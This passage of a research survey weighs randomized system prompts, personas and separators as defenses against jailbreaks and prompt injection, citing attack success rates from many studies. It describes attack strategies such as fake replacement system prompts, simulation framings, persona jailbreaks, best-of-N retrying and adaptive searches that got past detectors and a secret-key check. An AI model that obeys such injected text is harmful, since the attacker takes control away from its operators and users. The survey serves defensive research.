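*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) first uses a classifier to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. Safe requests go straight to the main model. For an unsafe one, a small guard model writes a new prompt that summarizes the task, lists its risky elements and gives instructions on what to refuse. The new prompt has to make sense on its own, so the main model may never need to read the attacker's wording. Another model then scores the reply, and if the score is too low, the guard model revises the prompt and tries again.

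They tested a single round of this defense on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and compared it with SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing. For PAIR, the attack success rates on three commercial models were:

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | EvoDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 chat | 13.1% | 11.9% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.6% | 23.8% | 21.9% | 6.3% |

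On GPT-5 chat, SmoothLLM made a difference of four requests out of the 320 tested. It also made ordinary answers worse. A judge had preferred 97.6% of them to an older model's answers, and that share fell to 86.3% with SmoothLLM, compared with 95.2% with EvoDefense. All the attacks in the table were prepared against the undefended models. In a separate test on four small open models, an attacker could revise its prompts up to 20 times against the defended system. It succeeded 5.6% to 11.3% of the time against EvoDefense, compared with 30.5% to 45.3% without a defense.

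*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that adapts the model's input partway through processing. A small neural network takes the model's internal representation of the request at that point and computes a defensive embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process as if it were one more word. The researchers trained the network so that the embedding leads the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The method requires access to the model's internals.

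They also tested a version that inserts the same learned embedding every time. On Vicuna, attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time with the fixed embedding and 0.68% with one adapted to each request. On OpenChat, another small open model, the rates were 79.3% and 0.97%. Varying the embedding helped, but the variation wasn't random, because the network computes each embedding from the request. Choosing randomly among embeddings computed for other requests would probably lose most of the benefit, since an embedding computed for a harmless question is meant to elicit a helpful answer.

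Other systems change over time. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a memory of safety rules that grows as the system encounters jailbreaks, so the rules applied to the same request may be different next week. As with a moving-target defense, an attacker's earlier knowledge of the system would be outdated, but each change is meant to block attacks like those already seen.

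### No direct test on frontier models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of randomly drawn system prompts as a jailbreak defense on a current frontier model. FlexLLM, the main experiment that includes them, used small models from 2023 and didn't measure the prompts' effect separately.

The closest recent design is by Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write 100 system prompts for one base model, Google's small Gemma-3-4b, and used 2,622 test requests, most of them attacks. Such data could show whether choosing a prompt at random works better than using the best single prompt. They instead used the similarity between configurations to predict from a few test requests how vulnerable a new configuration would be, and to decide which existing defense to copy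 to it.

The researchers also used fixed attack texts that they hadn't tuned to any of the 100 prompts, so the results couldn't show a benefit from unpredictability.

A fixed list of jailbreak prompts may succeed too rarely on the newest models to measure a defense's effect. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports about 50,000 attempts on each model using static templates that disguise harmful requests, which succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive attack that searches through a tree of rewritten prompts succeeded in 8.52% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5, so a test of random system prompts on these models would need adaptive attacks like this one.

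## Do attacks carry over between system prompts and personas?

Choosing prompts at random helps only if the attacks that work best on one prompt work less well on others. Most research on system prompts and personas measures the average attack success rate under each prompt, which doesn't show whether different attacks succeed under different prompts. For example, a prompt can halve every attack's success rate without changing which attack works best.

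Suppose the company with the CV screener tests two attacks on four prompts, with these invented results:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 80% | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Second attack | 40% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Prompts A and B differ only in level. The company should always use B, which limits the attacker to a 40% success rate, because an even draw from the two would let the first attack succeed 60% of the time. Prompts C and D differ in pattern. An attacker who knows which of the two the company uses succeeds 80% of the time, and an even draw lowers this to 50%. Attacks on C and D have the same average success rate, 50%, so reporting only averages would hide the difference between them.

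The conclusion about A and B holds for any number of prompts if every success rate V(a,c) is the product of an attack's strength s(a) and a prompt's weakness w(c). The attacker then does best by sending the strongest text, whichever prompt is drawn. That text succeeds with probability s_max Σ p(c) w(c), which is lowest when the company always uses the prompt with the smallest w. Sengupta and colleagues' δ is still 0.51 for A and B, so it again overstates the benefit of randomizing.

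### Prompts that tell the agent what to check

The system prompt can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested email agents that decide on their own whether to follow the links in a message. Eleven models judged the same 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under each of ten system prompts. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first, and 97% when it described an assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays. That range is wider than the 21% to 95% for different wordings around random separators. Averaged over the 11 models, the share of phishing emails let through ranged from 7% to 55% across the six general prompts. But the prompt that let through the least phishing also led the models to block 57% of legitimate emails, so much of its advantage came from making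 them more likely to block any email.

Litvak's results also contain a real difference in pattern. Some of the prompts told the agent to compare the sender's domain with the domain of the link, since the two rarely match in ordinary phishing. For about $10 a year, however, an attacker can register a domain and use it for both. The collection included 73 phishing emails of this kind. These are the shares that the agents let through, averaged over the 11 models:

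| System prompt | Ordinary phishing | Phishing with matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 45% | 19% |
| Compare the domains | 15% | 57% |
| Compare the domains and distrust the content | 8% | 54% |
| A more aggressive variant | 1% | 12% |
| Security first | 7% | 3% |

The first and third prompts have opposite weaknesses. If a company drew the minimal prompt 64% of the time and the third prompt 36% of the time, a phisher who knew which prompts were in the pool but not which one had been drawn would succeed about 31% of the time with either kind of email. The phisher would succeed 45% of the time against the minimal prompt alone and 54% of the time against the third prompt alone.

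The value of this gain depends on which other prompts are available. Each of the last two prompts does better against both kinds of email than the 31% mix, and mixing those two would lower the phisher's best rate only from 6.9% to about 5.5%. The company might still reject them because of false alarms. The aggressive variant wrongly flagged from 5% of legitimate emails on Grok 4.1 to 90% on DeepSeek v3.2.

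The opposite weaknesses came from the rule in the prompt. Models often cited the matching domains when explaining why they had let an email through. Grok noticed one link's strange path but decided that it did not outweigh the matching domains. The second and third prompts share the rule and have almost the same weakness to matching domains, even though one of them also warns about deceptive content. A pool of prompts that state one rule in different words would probably behave like these two.

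The figures may not apply directly to injections, because phishing emails are meant to deceive an agent, while injections are meant to command it. The figures are also averages over models, so an operator with one base model would need the figures for that model. With the prompt based on comparing domains, GPT-4o-mini missed 1% of ordinary phishing and 70% of phishing with matching domains, while Qwen 3 missed 3% and 5%.

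### One text sent to thousands of custom GPTs

More direct evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT store, where anyone can publish a version of ChatGPT with their own instructions, and sometimes their own files and tools. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, sent the same seven attack texts to GPTs from the store, one text for each type of attack. Their sample contains 14,904 GPTs, but the counts they give by category add up to 4,648 tested. The last two columns show the categories in which each text did worst and best:

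| Attack | All GPTs | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play request for dangerous instructions | 96.5% | 90.6% (images) | 98.7% (programming) |
| Leak of the system prompt | 92.9% | 88.5% (images) | 95.3% (programming) |
| Phishing email | 91.2% | 87.3% (lifestyle) | 96.6% (writing) |
| Social engineering message | 80.1% | 53.5% (other) | 93.8% (productivity) |
| Malware | 69.5% | 39.1% (images) | 88.3% (programming) |
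| Reverse psychology | 51.4% | 36.6% (lifestyle) | 62.0% (uncategorized) |
| Unrestricted persona | 6.0% | 2.0% (education) | 19.3% (images) |

The role-play text worked on 4,486 of the 4,648 GPTs without being tuned to any of them. If an operator drew a system prompt at random from this collection, the text would still succeed 96.5% of the time. By the measure used for memory layouts, these thousands of prompts would provide about 0.05 bits of protection. The unrestricted persona rarely worked, but an attacker would choose a different text.

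The results also suggest that many of the differences between GPTs are in how well they resist attacks in general. The researchers counted how many attacks each of the 4,248 GPTs in seven of the categories resisted. If resistance to one attack had been unrelated to resistance to the others, the expected number of GPTs resisting every attack would have been well below one, but 20 did. About 57 would have been expected to fail every test, but 105 did. Ogundoyin and colleagues attribute the safer GPTs' resistance to stricter instructions and to builders who changed little of the model's default behavior. An operator should copy the safer GPTs' instructions and use them every time.

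The types of GPT also differed somewhat in which attacks worked on them. Programming GPTs were more likely than productivity GPTs to write malware (88% against 69%) but much less likely to write the social engineering message (55% against 94%). However, these GPTs have different jobs, and the two attacks have different goals. The company's CV screeners must all do the same job, so a useful defense would need them to differ in which attacks with the same goal work on them. The experiment couldn't measure this because it used only one text per goal.

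The experiment has other limits. Ogundoyin and colleagues apparently sent each text once, so some of the failures may be due to chance. They identified the base models by asking the GPTs, which is unreliable. The GPTs that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, both now old. The same texts were less successful on eight OpenAI models without custom instructions, none of which wrote the phishing email. This may mean custom instructions often weaken a model's safeguards, although several of the eight were newer than the models behind the GPTs.

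Texts that extract the system prompt also carry over widely, which threatens the secrecy that randomization depends on. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reports that simple requests extracted the system prompt from 97.2% of the GPTs tested, and *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) reports a rate of 80.2%. For GPTs with instructions to protect their prompts, the rate ranged from 21.1% for role-play to 84.2% for a method that fills the context with examples. All the percentages reported for these protected GPTs match fractions of 19, so the sample was probably small. But the protective instructions seem to have worked against the simple techniques and failed against the best one, which is the one that matters if the attacker can choose.

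### Templates that work across deployments

Public competitions test a wider range of agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with 22 models and 44 scenarios, where each scenario had its own role, rules and tools. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk who could open 100 patients' records but was allowed to discuss only the current user's. Nearly 2,000 participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks in a month, more than 62,000 of which succeeded.

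Most successful attacks were tailored to one scenario and model, but some were templates that needed only a new harmful request to work elsewhere. One such template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model's weights stayed the same across scenarios, while the system prompt, tools and goal all changed.

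The prompts in one agent's pool would differ far less than these scenarios do, so a template like this should carry over more often within the pool, other things being equal. But the figures have two weaknesses as evidence. The organizers chose the template as an example of an unusually general attack, and it may have failed in some scenarios because the harmful action was hard to elicit with any text, which would again be a difference in level.

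One of the most common strategies was to include text disguised as a new system prompt. Some attackers added an exception to a single rule, while others supplied a complete replacement. Variants of the strategy worked on every model and every target behavior. If the model accepts a complete replacement, the contents of the original prompt, including any persona, make no difference.

The 2026 competition run by Dziemian and colleagues produced a similar result. The most general strategy consisted of 63 nearly identical texts that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, the texts succeeded on nine models and 21 of the 41 target behaviors, while the next most general group succeeded on only eight behaviors. The 21 behaviors include any on which at least one text worked on at least one model, so the figure shows how broadly the strategy worked rather than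 its success rate.

Dziemian and colleagues also compared attack strategies across agents that call tools, write code or operate a screen. The three most successful strategies for each type had only one in common. Agents with different jobs may therefore have usefully different weaknesses, perhaps because their tools and the attackers' goals differ. But a random persona doesn't change an agent's job, its tools or the attackers' goals.

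In another experiment, they took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded at least once and reran them on all the models. Many failed even on the model they had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, about half or more succeeded again. To measure transfer properly, an evaluator who tries old attacks on a new system prompt should therefore also rerun them on the old prompt and compare the results. If an attack works 60% of the time when repeated on the old prompt and 55% of the time on the new one, the new prompt has lowered its success rate by five percentage points. Assuming that the attack always worked on the old prompt would give a drop of 45 points.

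The same correction may apply to the Sophos test, since some of the jailbreaks that stopped working after a change might have failed on a second try even without the change.

### Transfer between models as indirect evidence

Attacks carry over even between models from different companies. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn. The copies contained injections meant to persuade the agent to click a button or link that led to a harmful site. Combining 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injection templates gave 630 attacks, and each model faced each attack once. GPT-5 clicked in 13% of cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%, the highest.

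Attacks that had beaten GPT-5 succeeded against the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had beaten DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attackers can develop an attack on the strongest model and expect it to work on weaker ones.

Much of this asymmetry arises because far more attacks beat DeepSeek-R1 than GPT-5. Of the attacks tested, 273 beat DeepSeek-R1, 80 beat GPT-5, and 71 beat both. Those 71 are 89% of the attacks that beat GPT-5 but only 26% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1. The overlap is still about twice the 35 attacks expected if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated.

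Switching at random between these two models would barely help against an attacker who had found one of the 71 attacks. Using each model half the time would let through 28% of all the attacks on the list, compared with 13% for GPT-5 alone. This is close to the worst case for randomization, in which any attack that defeats the stronger configuration also defeats the weaker one.

The competition data show the same tendency. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the earlier competition, models from the same developer also had similar weaknesses, as might be expected if they share training methods.

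In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes a jailbreak carry over between models. They ran 10,329 jailbreaks on 20 open models, with ten replies to each, and defined two quantities.

- A jailbreak's strength on the source model is the average harmfulness score of its ten replies, from 0 to 1.
- Two models are similar if they treat the same inputs as alike. The researchers gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in each model's internal representations, and measured how far the two sets of neighbors overlapped.

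Angell and colleagues found that the more similar two models' representations were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. They also trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless questions. This made the models' representations more similar to the other model's and increased transfer, which suggests that similarity is at least partly a cause of transfer.

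Two agents on one base model have identical weights, so they should be more alike than any two models in that study. If strong attacks can transfer between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, changing an agent's persona from "patient recruiter" to "terse auditor" will probably do little to stop them.

This inference could still be wrong, because the same model represents the same text differently under different system prompts. The difference could be large for some pairs of prompts. None of these studies measured the similarity between one model's representations under two system prompts, though the same nearest-neighbor method would work for that.

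A prompt can also contain a rule aimed at a particular attack, as the phishing results show. Two copies of one model with different rules may then differ more in their weaknesses than two different models with the same rule. Attacks also vary in how much they depend on the prompt. The TRAP injections use persuasion, which should survive a change of prompt better than a suffix that a program has optimized character by character. But wording still matters. When Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to a fifth of an injection's text to mention the agent's actual task, success rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar site and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food delivery site. To do this, an attacker needs to know the task, which a new persona doesn't hide.

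A direct test would tune separate attacks to each of several system prompts on one base model, then try every attack on every prompt, including a rerun on the prompt it was tuned to. None of the studies above did this. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* comes nearest. It found that the persona affected how often jailbreaks succeeded, but that knowing the persona made little difference to the attacker's search. This would be expected if personas differ in how vulnerable they are overall rather than in which attacks work on them.

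### Personas far from the default assistant

Personas are a special case because attackers have long used them in jailbreaks. A common type asks the model to play a character who has no rules. An operator who assigns random personas uses the same mechanism for defense, so it matters how ordinary personas affect refusals.

Developers train chat models to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured how far other characters are from this assistant inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

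1. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role.
2. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations over its answers, which gave one vector per role.
3. They did the same for the model's default behavior.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the default vector. The result is a direction that they call the Assistant Axis.

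An answer's position along this axis indicates how much the model is acting as the default assistant. In all three models, the axis is close to the main direction along which the roles differ. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie near the assistant, while bards, ghosts and hermits lie far from it.

Hostile personas were very effective jailbreaks. Given 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from an earlier collection of persona jailbreaks, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Without the persona, they gave harmful answers to the same kind of question 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The personas in that collection were chosen because they were likely to comply, such as an extremist who promotes violence, so the higher rates show the effect of the worst personas.

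In a second experiment, closer to what an operator would do, Lu and colleagues gave the models each of the 275 roles with an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models that had stayed at the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

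At these correlations, distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between first turns. The character also matters, since a demon led to more harmful answers than an angel even though the two are about equally far from the assistant. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that leaving the default persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. When they pushed the models' activations toward the assistant during persona jailbreaks, harmful answers became much rarer, so the link between distance and harmful answers is more than a correlation.

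This creates a conflict between variety and safety for operators. Personas close to the assistant are safer, but they may be too similar to have different weaknesses. Without intervention, the models typically took on roles such as lawyer or debugger while still describing themselves as AIs, so a pool of recruiters, auditors and clerks may leave most of what a jailbreak exploits unchanged. Adding a pirate and a ghost would increase variety, but these personas would have weaker safeguards, and an attacker who knows the pool can target the weakest ones.

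The operator's choice of persona also doesn't determine which character the model plays later. In simulated conversations without a system prompt, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted when the user described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. A user who chats with an agent can probably move it away from its assigned persona, while someone who plants text in a CV has fewer chances.

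Attackers can also supply a persona of their own. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), persona prompts written as attacks cut refusals of harmful requests from 99.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4o and from 98.7% to 1.3% on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then tried three defenses:

| Defense | Refusals, GPT-4o | Refusals, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| System prompt that warns against bad personas | 48.5% | 5.0% |
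| Rewording the attacker's persona prompt | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Prompt that gives safety priority | 16.2% | 18.5% |

The best defense for GPT-4o was the worst for GPT-4o-mini, so an operator can't assume that a good prompt for one base model will be good for another. In the third row, where another model rephrased the attacker's persona, the refusal rate recovered to between a quarter and a third. The exact words therefore mattered somewhat, but in most cases the reworded persona still kept the model from refusing. These are refusal rates, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

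### Personas that strengthen refusals

Some personas make a model safer. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas, including eight subject experts and a "Safety Monitor", on six models. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, the Safety Monitor raised refusals of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. Refusals also rose on two other safety benchmarks. A minimal version of the persona raised the JailbreakBench figure by 8.9 points, half as much as the longer, more detailed version.

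Hu and colleagues explain this by noting that developers teach a model to refuse in the same stage of training in which it learns to follow system prompts, so a persona can amplify refusals that are already there. The effect was larger in models with more training on system prompts. It disappeared in two models that had been retrained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Those two models refused none of the attacks under any persona, apparently because their retraining had included no safety examples and left no refusals to amplify. Expert personas also lowered scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0% or lower.

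A gain of almost 18 points is substantial for a change that needs no access to the weights, but an operator can get all of it without randomizing, by using the Safety Monitor for every request. Mixing in a second persona would make sense only if it resisted the jailbreaks that still get past the Safety Monitor, and average refusal rates can't show whether it does. Until someone measures that, an operator who wants variety could keep the protective instructions in every prompt and randomize only the text around them.

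## What happens when the attacker adapts to the randomization?

Most tests of random separators, prompts and personas replayed attacks written without the defense in mind. An attacker who knows that the CV screener draws its prompt from a pool can do better by looking for one text that works against most of the prompts in the pool, retrying until a favorable prompt comes up, or finding out which prompt is in use.

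### One text for the whole pool

Researchers developed the method for attacking a whole pool at once in work on image classifiers. The usual attack changes the image in many small steps, each following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely. If the defense randomly crops or resizes the image each time, the gradient differs from one step to the next, and a change that helps the attack on one crop may hurt it on another.

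Expectation over transformation deals with this by averaging over the random draws. The attacker looks for the change δ to an image x that maximizes

E[L(f(t(x + δ)))],

where t is the random transformation, f is the classifier and L measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling some transformations at each step. They need to know the range of possible transformations, but not which one the defender will draw.

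Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied this method to several new random defenses. One defense randomly resized and padded each image. It kept 32.8% accuracy when its designers attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. They dismissed an attack on the full range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack and cut the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

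Another defense randomly switched off some of the network's neurons. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took a single step along a single gradient. That gradient depended on one random draw, so it was a poor guide to the next. When Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each, accuracy fell to 9% for small changes to the image and to zero for changes twice as large. Both defenses had looked strong because the original attacks were tuned to too few draws.

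The same approach works for prompts. The attacker wants the text a with the highest average success rate over the pool, Σ p(c) V(a,c). With access to the base model's weights, they can average gradients over many prompts. Without that access, they can run each candidate text under a sample of prompts, keep the texts with the best averages, alter them and repeat. In the screener example, a text tuned to one persona averages 0.37, but this search might find something like the universal attack that reaches 0.6.

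Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration on a language model in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*. They used the gradients of Llama-2-7B to optimize a 150-token injection on five training examples with varying instructions and documents, then tested it on 1,400 examples from seven tasks. When the goal was to make the model give one fixed reply, the injection succeeded 81% of the time on average, while the hand-written attacks they tried never succeeded. Its lowest success rate was 36%, on summarization, a task whose instruction wasn't in the training examples.

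Liu and colleagues also tested five defenses, including separators and a repeated reminder of the task. The defenses reduced the attack's success by 32%. After they adapted the attack using expectation over transformation, it recovered to 85% of its original success. The attack needs the model's weights, and they acknowledge that it does poorly against filters that look for improbable text.

Attackers can also average over randomness without using gradients. *Maatphor* (Salem, Paverd and Köpf, 2023) uses a language model to rewrite failed prompt injections. It places each new version at several positions in a web page, runs it five times by default, and reports the success rate to the language model, which then writes the next version. Starting from injections that never worked, it found versions that worked at least 60% of the time within 40 rounds. The success rate already averages over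 the injection's position and the target model's randomness, so an attacker could average over random system prompts in the same way.

### How much the randomness contributed

Attackers often don't need to average over many random draws at each step, as expectation over transformation does. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) took five random defenses that earlier researchers had broken with that method and attacked them again without it. Using a single draw per step, and in some cases more or smaller steps, they succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Against random resizing they needed 200 gradient computations, while the original attack used 30,000. An ordinary attack takes many steps, with a new draw at each one, so it averages over the draws anyway.

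Explicit averaging did help against heavy random noise, raising the attack's success rate from 34.8% to 40.3% with the same number of gradient computations. But this much noise also causes a classifier to make more mistakes on ordinary images unless its designers retrain it to handle the noise, and retraining weakens the defense.

Gao and colleagues explain why with a simple model. A classifier receives numbers from two groups, one centered on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and uses the sign to guess the group. An attacker can shift each number by a small amount. The defense adds a random number, averaging 1, before the classifier sees it. If the attacker can shift each number by 0.5 and the random number has a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these results:

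| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random shift | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Random shift, classifier adjusted for it | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| The same, with a vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The last column is a common measure of robustness, and it improves when the defense adds the random shift. But the classifier now makes so many mistakes of its own that it gets fewer answers right under attack than it did with no defense. Adjusting the classifier and taking a vote restore its accuracy but remove the apparent robustness. Gao and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds in their model and also found it in real networks. After they retrained a network to handle a defense that applied up to six random image transformations, attacks succeeded nearly every time.

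The company wants its patient recruiter and terse auditor personas to give an honest CV the same score. If it achieves this by making the model largely ignore the persona, an attack will probably work equally well under both. The company needs personas that score honest CVs the same and malicious ones differently. Gao and colleagues similarly recommend that randomness in future image defenses affect only the attacker's inputs.

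A randomized defense's strength can also come from something other than randomness. Lucas and colleagues attacked three such defenses, each with its usual randomness and with the random numbers fixed in advance. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five or more noisy copies of the input. For a defense that cleans up images with an energy-based model, their robustness was nearly identical throughout.

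The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. It kept 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise and 67% with the same noise every time, so varying the noise helped. But alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and rotating through three gave 88%. If prompts behaved similarly, an operator would gain little from using hundreds of prompts instead of a few. The attack also did not exploit the fixed order of the patterns, which an informed attacker could predict.

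*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined more of these defenses and similarly concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defense unless the design relies on it in a principled way.

### Trying until it works

An attacker who can try repeatedly can also succeed without a text that works on most of the pool. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the screener's 0.37 per try becomes 0.90 after five tries.

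Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how often an attacker succeeds by simply retrying. Their program randomly scrambled letters, changed capitalization and altered characters in a harmful request, sending new versions until one produced a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. The program got harmful answers to 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it reached 50% within 100 tries, at a cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000.

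These models are now two years old, but the way attack success grew with more tries is still informative. If every request had been equally vulnerable, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would have risen above 99% after 1,000. Growth was much slower because some requests worked quickly and others failed thousands of times. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve −log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ, where ASR is the attack success rate after N tries and a and b are constants for each model. Fitted to only the first 1,000 tries, the curve predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law, so predictions much further ahead are less certain.

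Randomness in the attacker's text mattered more than randomness in the model. With 500 tries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, altered requests succeeded 68% of the time, about 3.5 times as often as repeating the original request. Because the attacker supplies this variation, using one fixed system prompt doesn't prevent the attack, and randomizing the prompt gives the attacker a second source of variation.

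An attack text that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. That rate is enough for an attacker who wants one harmful answer, but not for one who wants to plant a reliable injection on a web page. The second attacker has more reason to optimize the text for its average success across randomizations.

Repeated tries can also reverse the ranking of two defenses, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found. One of the defenses they tested, SAGE, tells the model to assess whether a request is harmful before answering it. The model generates this verdict along with the answer, so each new try redraws the safety decision. The other, LlamaGuard, is a separate classifier that blocks requests it considers harmful. Zhang and colleagues made 100 tries at each of 100 harmful behaviors on Google's Gemma-2-9B:

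| Defense | Individual tries stopped | Behaviors obtained within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 12 of 100 |
| LlamaGuard | 95.6% | 10 of 100 |

SAGE let through about 20 of the 10,000 tries and LlamaGuard about 440. But SAGE's failures were spread over 12 behaviors, while LlamaGuard's were concentrated on ten, where the attacker succeeded repeatedly. A system that draws a new prompt for each request could spread its failures as SAGE did. The attacker's average success rate per try would then be very low, but an attacker who kept trying would still get much of what they wanted.

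The effect was larger on Llama-3.1-8B. Requests disguised as code-completion tasks got past SAGE 4.7% of the time on a single try, and within 100 tries they worked for 67 of the 100 behaviors. The independence formula predicts 99, so it again overstates the attacker's progress when requests differ in difficulty. For 24 of the 67 behaviors, at least one answer contained specific, usable detail.

Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate step that always gives the same verdict on the same text. An attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting that text to the screen, but can still get through by changing it. In another of their tests, a classifier failed on 13 of the 100 behaviors when the attack text didn't vary and on 57 when it did.

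### Learning the draw

If the attacker finds out which prompt the screener is using before the company draws a new one, the next try's chance of success rises from 0.37 to 0.9. If the attacker has an even chance of learning the prompt before it changes, the average chance of success is about 0.64. Leaked memory addresses defeated address randomization in the same way.

Language models are poor at keeping such secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports on models that leaked every planted secret. The only defense that held in those tests was a filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

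A filter of this kind works well for random separators, because the software can search each reply for the exact string and remove it. It is less effective for personas, because the model can paraphrase its instructions. An attacker who can read the replies may also be able to identify the persona from their style, even without extracting the prompt, since a terse auditor presumably writes differently from a patient recruiter.

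Some recent work tries to make secrecy unnecessary. *LTBD* (2026) describes separators made of learned embeddings instead of ordinary text. In one test, the attacker knew all four separators and how the prompt used them, and tried five ways of forging the boundaries. The forgeries gave almost no advantage over a plain injection. However, the model had seen the same five kinds of forgery in training, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a new one.

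### The search against twelve defenses

The broadest adaptive test of language model defenses is the one by Nasr and colleagues. In most of their tests on agents, one language model proposed new attack texts, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept the best texts for further changes, with up to 800 tries per scenario. They used reinforcement learning for most of the other defenses. These are the main results:

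| Type of defense | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for all three |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate attack detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A secret check | Data Sentinel, MELON | over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

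In its original test, MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's own test procedure where they could, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's.

The last row matters most for randomization, because both defenses depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model the outside text and instructs it to repeat a secret key while ignoring that text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system treats the text as an injection. The adaptive attack got around this check by redefining the user's task while still letting the model repeat the key.

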